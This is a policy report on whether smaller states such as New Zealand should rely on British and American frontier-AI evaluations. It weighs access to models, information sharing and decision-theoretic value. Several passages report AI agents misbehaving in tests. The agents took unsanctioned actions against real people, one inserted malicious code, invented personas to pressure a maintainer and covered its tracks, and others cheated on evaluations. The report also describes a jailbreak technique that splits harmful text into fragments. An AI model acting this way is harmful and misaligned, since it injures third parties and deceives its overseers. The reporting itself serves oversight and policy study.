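# Relying on Foreign AI Evaluations or Having No National Testing

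## The choice facing a government that cannot test frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build frontier models, and people almost everywhere use them. Since 2023, some governments have set up bodies to test these models for dangerous abilities. The two most important are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre at the standards agency NIST. Most governments have no comparable body. They can use British and American findings, which makes them relying states, or make decisions about AI without any government test evidence.

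New Zealand is in this position. In July 2026, after Australia's prime minister announced an Office of AI, Alistair Knott, a professor at Victoria University of Wellington, wrote in the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia’s ‘Office of AI’?* that New Zealand needs such an office "and can readily get one". He noted that in 2019 his own group proposed a body to regulate the government's use of AI, that others want an AI safety institute for the newer, more powerful models, and that a recent letter to party leaders covers both. The government has kept to what Knott calls a "light touch". Mitchell (2026) reported in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* that academics renewed the call for a national office or institute in September 2026. They doubted that countries could agree on a global pact to restrain AI, and wanted domestic oversight and a stronger voice abroad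 instead.

An office and an institute would need different resources. Addressing the harms that the academics named in September, including deepfakes and discrimination, requires regulators and lawyers more than a laboratory. Finding out whether an unreleased model can run a cyber attack by itself requires resources that New Zealand does not have. The country's current public funding for AI has another purpose. *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform* (2025), from the business ministry, MBIE, describes up to NZ$70 million over seven years to speed up innovation and grow high-tech firms.

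### What a frontier test looks for

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no threshold for parameter count or training compute, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. In practice, the AI Security Institute has picked systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose ability. Test results become outdated quickly; for example, in one narrow suite run by the Institute, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete unaided has been doubling every few months.

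An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is automated. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes this as giving the model test items by a repeatable method and scoring each answer without human judgement, often with another language model. Government testing of frontier models goes well beyond this, and most of it falls into four categories.

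Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks start with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden string of text. They then move to simulated networks, where an attack succeeds only if the model gets many steps right in order. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the AI Security Institute's multi-step simulations.

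*Biological and chemical misuse.* A model might help someone make a weapon they could not otherwise make. Some tests examine this risk indirectly. In October 2026, for example, the institute published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools achieves less than it seems to.

Loss-of-control tests check whether a model will copy itself to other machines, break out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs), sabotage safety research or take other harmful actions that nobody requested. In simulations AISI reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

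In safeguard tests, evaluators try to extract help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's refusals across many requests.

### Why few governments can do it

Anyone can question a released model, but a pre-deployment test needs the developer's consent, which the British and American bodies obtain through voluntary agreements. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers gave these bodies deep system access in 2025, which is more than a customer would get. Deep access helps evaluators distinguish a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place, as the World Internet Conference asks them to do. An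 ordinary user sees only the two combined, and cannot tell whether a refusal means that the model lacks the knowledge or that a filter is hiding it.

Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download their parameters and test them without permission, but they are less capable than the best closed models. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. A government that could test only open models would therefore learn what frontier models can do some months late.

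A government also needs trained staff to test models, because scores alone can be misleading. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so people with the right training have to review what a model actually did. Some of the knowledge they need is secret. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) argues that government institutes are well suited to tests with national security implications because they combine technical skill with a connection to the state.

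AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use during a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An evaluator on a tight budget will therefore tend to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. Testing also needs secure facilities, and even a rich institute can get security wrong. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents under test at AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later described changes to the security of its test environment.

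In the United States, too, existing government capacity is insufficient for extreme risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The paper proposes an enlarged centre with dedicated high-security computing.

### Who has the capacity

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. New Zealand's research platform, which has a different purpose, gets about NZ$10 million a year, a small fraction of the institute's funding.

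AISI started smaller, and its early history is a better guide for a smaller state. In February 2024 it reported that it had hired 23 researchers since October and had begun pre-deployment testing. By May its technical team had more than 30 people. A few dozen specialists were then enough to test frontier models, with the backing of a government that the companies wanted to work with. A team that size may not be enough today, because long agent runs use far more computing than the question-and-answer tests common in 2024.

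Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of testing bodies that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in late 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Britain, France, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, the only one in Africa. New Zealand does not belong. Britain coordinates the network, whose members compare methods and run joint testing exercises in which several of them share tasks, languages and analysis. A member cannot necessarily test an unreleased frontier model alone. INESIA, the French member, advises evaluators short of time, computing, access and expertise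 to settle first which decision the result will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if something turns up.

The American centre has changed its name and its emphasis. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses a longer name but still lists an assessment under the old abbreviation. The change follows a presidential order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported in September. A foreign reader can learn more from the centre's duties than from its new name, which does not indicate how capable the tested models are. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and represents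 US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The number of countries with any testing capacity is harder to establish. The World Internet Conference study, co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 40% had "relatively stable arrangements" for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), system-level evaluation and safety auditing. That means at most nine countries, and the study's other figures for technical safety imply at least six. Even this overstates what governments can do, because a country can qualify on results that its companies have published. Having a large AI developer therefore counts in a country's favour whether or not any official can run a test. However, the researchers recorded a "no" wherever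 they found no public evidence, so they could have missed confidential work. The sample did not include New Zealand.

### What remains without a national test

A government with no testing body can still get information about frontier models. Developers publish their own safety reports. Outside evaluators also work independently of any state, including METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests for autonomous replication, and Apollo Research, a London start-up that studies deceptive behaviour. Security agencies pass on warnings. In June 2026, for example, New Zealand's cyber security centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) issued a call to prepare for frontier AI (NCSC, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, 2026). AISI also publishes many of its findings online, where a government can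 read them without an agreement.

Officials who learn about foreign evaluations only through the press can get a different finding from the one the evaluator published. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Marta Granados Hernández wrote that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had warned that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI's own summary makes the narrower claim that the model showed significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations.

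### The two positions

The first argument for relying on foreign results is access. According to CEPA, AISI was the only non-American body that could judge the safety of Mythos before a general release, and it published within a week. A new institute in Wellington would have had nothing to test. Much of what AISI measures also applies in other countries, since a model that can attack a network in a British simulation has the same skill when someone uses it against a New Zealand hospital. The results may be incomplete, but most states would otherwise have only the developer's word, and reading a published evaluation costs almost nothing compared with £66 million a year. Adan and colleagues argue that an institute in every country might be wasteful duplication, and that sharing results would keep governments informed even if only some of them had access to the models. On this view, a small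 state should use the best evidence available and spend its own money on problems that nobody else will solve for it.

Opponents of reliance object that a government cannot check a foreign test result for itself. A ministry with no evaluators of its own may not know which version of the model the foreign team tested, how hard the team tried to draw out its abilities, or which risks it left untested. The ministry may then tell the cabinet that a model is safe when the British have only tested it. The test may also miss what matters locally. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that network members agree safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. The testing state also has its own interests, which in the American case are written into the centre's duties. Finally, a free foreign result weakens the argument for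 paying for domestic expertise, an effect economists call crowding out, and after some years the country has nobody who could recognise a bad result.

These positions disagree less about foreign warnings than about foreign reassurance. When a foreign test finds that a model is dangerous, a small state has a reason to look harder, and a mistaken warning mostly causes some delay. But the state may stop looking if a foreign test finds no serious danger, so the quality of the test and the state's ability to judge it matter much more in that case.

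## How a foreign test result reaches a smaller state, and how it can fail to arrive

Officials in a relying state can judge a British test result only if it reaches them. The developer first has to give AISI access to the model. AISI then chooses and runs its tests, and reports its findings to the developer and the British government. It may share some of these findings with partner governments, and it publishes some. A state outside those partnerships usually gets only the published findings.

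### Access to the model

A developer can refuse a pre-deployment test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments, as CEPA notes. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers expertise for industry-wide standards and says it does not want to mandate requirements. Cybersecurity Dive described CAISI's new evaluations as voluntary too, although the Trump administration was also considering mandatory reviews. In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had settled on a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can hack.

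According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the deep access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in 2025 included non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In cyber tests, AISI can also switch off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

A state that relies on foreign tests is not a party to these agreements. It cannot require a developer to submit a model, and AISI cannot do so on its behalf. If New Zealand asked the UK to test a particular model before release, the UK might be willing but unable to do so.

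### The choice of tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it concentrates on models near the state of the art and had tested more than 30 by December 2025. A state whose schools or clinics use an older, cheaper model therefore cannot count on a British result for it. AISI sometimes assesses models from outside the leading American companies. In July 2026, it published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the best closed American models on cyber capability.

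The testers also decide how much computing power an agent may use, whether it can reach the internet, and whether anyone defends the simulated network it attacks. Each choice changes the score. A state that relies on these tests might prefer one in te reo Māori, or one against the software its hospitals run, but it has no way to commission either.

Members of the international network have a little more influence. In 2025 they jointly tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which were run in nine languages, and Britain led the cyber tests. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so even the governments that took part gained better methods more than findings about particular models.

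### The developer and the home government

The developer gets findings it can act on. Anthropic has described some of what the British and American testers found in its safeguards. The testers produced universal jailbreaks by breaking harmful text into fragments and placing them in a context that looked innocent, and Anthropic then made targeted changes to its filters. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic also used to improve its safeguards.

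Some secrecy at this stage protects everyone, since a working jailbreak would be as useful to an attacker as to the developer. But it leaves a state that relies on foreign tests unable to check whether a published weakness still exists or was fixed weeks earlier. Its ministry has to take the developer's word unless AISI tests the model again and publishes the result.

The British government uses AISI's findings in its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Some findings may be hard to pass on. If a national security test draws on secret information, an outsider may get the conclusion without the evidence behind it.

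### What partner governments receive

International partnerships on AI differ in what they share. *Updates on AISI's work*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), records an agreement with the United States in April 2024 to test models jointly, exchange staff and share access to models. An agreement with the Australian institute in May 2026 covers best practice in evaluation and sharing research findings. Germany signed a joint statement with Britain in June 2026 on managing the risks of advanced AI. As AISI summarises them, only the American agreement includes access to models. New Zealand appears in none of these announcements, though its cyber security centre works with Britain's through the Five Eyes.

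The network's founding members promised to share research, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which leaves each institute to decide what is appropriate. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide. It is one researcher's suggestion, written during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and neither institute has to follow it. The paper explains, from the testers' point of view, why they might withhold what a relying state wants most.

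Thurnherr starts with information that would help the other institutes by building trust or capacity, or by bringing them closer to agreement about the risks. Under this approach, the institutes withhold such information from the network for the time being if a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security, or if the information includes a company's sensitive proprietary material. They may still give it to a trusted ally. If neither concern applies, they share it with the network. They judge unclear cases one at a time.

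| Thurnherr's category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons from building an institute, evaluation and risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, detailed test methods, capability forecasts, test results released after the model | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before the model's release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold from the network by default |

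One reason to withhold test methods and results from other governments is that they could leak. A detailed test method includes the techniques that draw out a dangerous ability, so a criminal could use it as instructions. Results can also help a rival developer by showing which lines of research are promising. The chance of a leak rises with each additional government that receives a document.

Thurnherr's other reason is the need to keep the companies' trust. A developer that gives access voluntarily can stop if its secrets begin to circulate among ten governments, and AISI could then no longer test its models or share the results. The secrecy is therefore linked to the weak legal position described above, and Thurnherr accepts that the institutes might have less need to keep companies friendly if they gained powers to compel them. While access remains voluntary, a smaller state that presses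 AISI for early results is asking it to risk losing the access it needs to produce them.

The testing states also have good reasons to share. Common standards spare their companies conflicting demands from different countries and give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Other institutes can contribute more if they know what the British and American institutes have already done. Thurnherr also warns against a research "monoculture", because several institutes should scrutinise some results independently, which they couldn't do if they avoided all duplication.

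AISI's record broadly fits the proposal. Much of the material in the lowest-risk category is already public. AISI has released Inspect, its testing software, and parts of its engineering playbook, and the network has published its first guidance on best practice. A small state that relies on foreign testing can download all of this without permission, but early results on unreleased models, and access to the models themselves, are much harder to get.

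### What reaches the public

AISI has been less open about its findings than CEPA suggests when it credits the institute with publishing its methods and findings openly. When Raconteur profiled AISI, the institute had published two detailed evaluations, although its work on safeguards covered 22 models and 1.8 million attempts to break them. All 22 models proved vulnerable to jailbreaks, but AISI had anonymised them, so a ministry choosing between two products could not tell which was harder to break. The titles and summaries of the posts AISI had listed by the end of 2025 name only five of the more than 30 models it tested as the subject of an evaluation. Other results may appear in research papers or developers' own safety reports, but officials have to know to look there.

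The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the process working well for a relying state. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to selected organisations. The AI Security Institute published its results on 13 April, so a ministry anywhere in the world could read an official assessment of a model that its own citizens could not yet use. The assessment came earlier than Thurnherr's categories would suggest, although the model's existence was already public.

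The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two sets of tests. In the capture-the-flag puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The score averages five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The text does not give the number of tasks, so readers cannot work out how precise the percentage is.

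The second set used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do them all. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

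Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a success rate. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Even the bottom of that range should worry a defender, because an attacker can try again. At 7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, if nobody noticed the failures.

That proviso matters because AISI's simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it a way into the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once someone had obtained access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

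Other details suggest that the test understated the model's ability. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when performance was still improving. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial control systems. AISI warned that this failure was little evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part.

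A relying state could act on this post immediately, because it contained a warning, the conditions under which the warning held, and advice to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. But no foreign institute could tell which of the state's own hospitals or councils resembled the undefended network without examining them. The post also covered only cyber attacks, so officials worried about biological weapons learned nothing about that risk.

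The figures also went out of date quickly. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. An official who quoted the April result in June would have been describing an older version, perhaps without knowing it, because the product's name had hardly changed.

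AISI itself had trouble keeping up with the pace. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, the newest models could complete tasks more than twice as long as models from six months earlier could. A result passed on six months late would therefore be a poor guide to what attackers could use.

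### The testing pause in the summer of 2026

Results can stop arriving because the institute that produces them has to stop testing. This happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI) after agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July 2026, an incident it disclosed in August. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the full extent of what the models could do.

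The investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

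AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July. Staff terminated the runs within an hour and found no resulting harm. AISI had left the internet open to the agents, so they had not broken out of a closed environment, and some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered this arrangement quickly enough as models improved. It also said that in several cases the agents had failed only narrowly.

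The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how it designs them. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity, which suggests that some tests were still on hold. If the pause began with the shutdown on 28 July, it lasted about nine weeks.

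Other testers had problems over the same period, so a relying state could not simply switch to one of them. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during tests by Irregular, a private security firm that had meant to keep them offline. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic had paused outside cyber testing of its models and announced its return on 31 August. British officials and private firms used similar methods on the same companies' models and had similar problems.

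During the pause, a relying state still had the results AISI had published between April and July, along with the developers' own reports. It also had the incident report, which in one respect was better evidence than a test score because it described what an agent had actually done to strangers. On 28 September, before announcing that it could resume most of its work, AISI published a new finding on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. But officials in relying states could not expect a full set of new British results on the most dangerous cyber abilities, which were changing from month to month that year.

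### The dispute over access in September and October

While AISI was repairing its test environment, it also lost early access to models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to AISI, according to two reports published on 9 September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Both described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out.

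An explanation came two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story the next day. The Americans wanted to secure their own systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

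The official's account is hard to reconcile with AISI's publication of results on Mythos Preview in April, six days after the announcement. Perhaps American reviewers had finished with that model early enough that nobody outside noticed a delay, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested. Either way, the motive makes sense from the American point of view. If a model can find security holes in American networks, US officials will want to close them before more people get access to the model. Even a close ally of the United States may therefore have to wait, and a state that relies on that ally will wait longer.

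The dispute affected more than one release. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to test them. Officials in Britain and in Wellington could still use the models as customers once they were on sale, but only with the filters on.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to a Reuters summary of the story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The two companies and the president's representatives did not immediately comment. The reports of the request and of its withdrawal were 17 days apart, but the gap in AISI's access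 had opened by 9 September at the latest, more than a month before the reversal. It may not have ended with the reversal, which allowed developers to share models but did not require them to.

The lack of a British test for Mythos 5.1 did less damage to states relying on one than it would have for a public product, because Anthropic had offered the model only to a set of American organisations and few people elsewhere could have been using it. Officials abroad had Anthropic's announcement and its promise to work with the US government on wider access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. This was useful because silence from AISI in September could have meant either that it had no access or that its riskiest tests were still on hold.

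Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were a more practical problem, since governments and businesses abroad could start using them at once. Officials there had the developers' safety reports and whatever they could learn by using the models themselves. They could also hope that the American review would find any serious danger and that Washington would warn them, but they had no right to its results. When CAISI began its new voluntary evaluations, Cybersecurity Dive had found it unclear which standards the centre would apply.

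AISI kept publishing after the reversal. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack in July, and three days later it released two studies on biological AI. None of the titles or summaries in its list of posts up to 26 October mentions a test of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

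## Why an imperfect foreign result can be worth more than none

A foreign test can be worth using even if it misses some dangerous models and wrongly flags some safe ones, because it can still improve a government's decisions on average. Decision theory offers a way to calculate the size of that improvement and to identify cases in which the result is worth nothing.

The value of information is how much a decision-maker's expected loss falls when a result is available before deciding. It equals the expected loss from the best choice without the result, minus the average loss from the best choice after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is.

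### A worked example

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to let hospitals use a new model, and it thinks the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.2. Adopting a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm, and adopting a safe one causes none. The ministry can instead take precautions, such as keeping the model away from patient records. Precautions prevent all of the harm, but they impose a burden equal to 10 units of harm whether the model is dangerous or safe.

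Without a test, adopting the model has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Taking precautions means losing 10, so the ministry takes them. Adoption would be better only if the probability of danger were below 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, and the ministry estimates it at 0.2.

Now suppose a foreign institute has tested the model. Its test flags 80% of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones (a false positive rate of 0.1). Out of 100 models like this one, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. The test flags 16 of the dangerous models and 8 of the safe ones, 24 in all. The other 76 get a clean result, and 4 of those are dangerous.

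- After a warning, the probability of danger is 16 ÷ 24, or about 0.67. Adoption would have an expected loss of 67, so the ministry takes precautions and loses 10.
- After a clean result, the probability of danger is 4 ÷ 76, or about 0.053. Adoption has an expected loss of 5.3, which is less than 10, so the ministry adopts the model.

The ministry gets a warning 24% of the time and a clean result 76% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.24 × 10 + 0.76 × 5.26 = 2.4 + 4.0 = 6.4. The test reduces the expected loss by 10 − 6.4 = 3.6. A perfect test would cut the loss to 2, because the ministry would take precautions only for the 20 dangerous models. The imperfect test therefore provides a little under half the benefit of a perfect one.

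If the unit were £1 million, the ministry would gain £3.6 million from each such decision just by reading a web page. A domestic institute with the same accuracy and AISI's annual budget of £66 million would have to inform 19 such decisions a year to cover its costs.

All of the gain in this example comes from clean results. The ministry would have taken precautions anyway, so a warning changes nothing. A clean result lets it skip them for 76 models in 100, which saves an average of 7.6 per model. Four of those 76 models are dangerous, and adopting them without precautions causes an average loss of 4 per model. The ministry still gains 3.6 per model on average, although that may not reassure a minister who has to answer for one of the four dangerous models.

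### Why the test cannot be expected to hurt

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell studied when one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and possible losses. He proved that this is true exactly when someone with the first experiment's result could imitate the second by adding random noise. Any test meets this condition when compared with no test, because anyone can discard the result. So a decision-maker who knows a test's reliability and may ignore it cannot expect to lose by having it.

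In the example, the ministry could decide in advance to take precautions whatever the institute finds. Its loss would then be 10, the same as with no test. It will depart from that plan only if it expects to lose less by doing so.

This guarantee covers the average over possible results, so a particular result can still lead the ministry to a worse decision about a model. It also depends on the result being free and on nobody else behaving differently because the ministry has it. These assumptions are fairly safe for a published evaluation. Attackers may learn something from AISI's posts, but they can read them whether or not the ministry does.

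### Biased evaluators

A foreign evaluator may have reasons to bias its findings. CAISI represents American interests, and AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. Neither fact shows that either body does this, but a state that relies on their findings should know how much a biased result would be worth.

A lenient evaluator might call a model dangerous only when the evidence is overwhelming. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.4 and its false positive rate is 0.01. If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, it flags 80 of them and 8 of the 800 safe ones. A warning therefore raises the probability of danger from 0.2 to 80 ÷ 88, or about 0.91. A clean result lowers it only to 120 ÷ 912, or about 0.13.

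The ministry adopts the model only when the probability is below 0.1, so it takes precautions even after a clean result, and the lenient test has no value to it. That changes if precautions bring a loss of 25 instead of 10, perhaps because the hospitals badly need the model. Without a test, the ministry would then adopt the model and expect to lose 20. With the lenient test, it would take precautions after a warning, which adds 0.088 × 25 = 2.2 to the expected loss, and adopt the model after a clean result, which adds 0.12 × 100 = 12. The total is 14.2, so the test reduces the expected loss by 5.8, and this time the whole reduction comes from the warnings.

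In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that under some reasonable conditions it is rational for a decision-maker to seek advice from a source that shares their own leaning. He assumed only that the decision-maker maximises utility and that advice is imperfect in a specified way. If a source that leans towards adoption advises against it, the evidence was probably strong. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that such unexpected advice is especially useful to leaders whom others will hold accountable for mistakes.

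By the same reasoning, a cautious government may do best with an alarmist evaluator. Suppose the evaluator flags 99% of dangerous models but also half of the safe ones. Its warnings are weak evidence of danger, but a clean result lowers the probability of danger to about 0.005. The table compares the ministry's expected loss under the different evaluators as precautions become more expensive.

| Evaluator | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Loss if precautions cost 10 | Loss if they cost 25 | Loss if they cost 60 |
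|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Balanced | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 10 | 18.4 |
| Lenient | 0.4 | 0.01 | 10 | 14.2 | 17.3 |
| Alarmist | 0.99 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 20 |

No test in the table does worse than having none, as Blackwell's result implies. But the best test varies by column, so states with different costs could reasonably prefer different foreign evaluators. When precautions are cheap, the alarmist evaluator narrowly beats the balanced one, despite wrongly flagging five times as many safe models. When precautions are very expensive, only a warning as strong as the lenient evaluator's is worth much.

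### Tests designed to persuade

These evaluators are biased in one direction, but none of them chose its error rates to produce a particular decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines a source that does choose them for that purpose. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the just verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but has to report the findings truthfully.

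The judge would acquit everyone if there were no evidence, and would convict only the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, so an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent. The judge's verdicts are correct 70% of the time, the same as with no investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

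A developer could do the same to the ministry. Suppose precautions cost 10 again, and the developer designs a test that never flags a safe model and catches five in nine dangerous ones. Out of 900 models, 180 are dangerous and the test flags 100 of them. The other 800 get a clean result, and 80 of those are dangerous, so the probability of danger is 0.1, just low enough for the ministry to adopt them. It adopts 800 models instead of none, and its expected loss is still 10.

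Even this developer has to run a test that catches more than half of the dangerous models, because a laxer test would not persuade a ministry that knew how lax it was. Knowledge of the test therefore protects the ministry and gives the developer a reason to test better.

Unlike the prosecutor in the example, a developer or an institute can often withhold an unwelcome finding. The ministry therefore also needs to know whether the evaluator would have published a bad result. If not, repeated reassuring reports are much weaker evidence than they seem.

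A state with a small team of its own might wonder whether to listen to a biased foreign institute as well. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between an ally who knows less and a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias. In the model, the leader sometimes does better to exclude the ally, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the informed adviser's bias grows large enough, the leader drops that adviser instead. This problem arises when advisers change their advice depending on who else is advising. AISI publishes the same post for everyone, so a small state can read it alongside its own team's work.

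### What an outside evaluator adds to the developer's own report

A ministry with no foreign test would usually still have the developer's safety report. Developers have a reason to reassure their customers, so their admissions deserve more weight than their reassurances. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained both. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. It also disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

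A ministry might accept those admissions but want someone else to check the conclusion that the risk was still low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that conclusion with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that various safeguards would probably limit the harm. A reader outside the company may be unable to tell whether some of these claims are much weaker than others.

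Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a research institute in Berkeley. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

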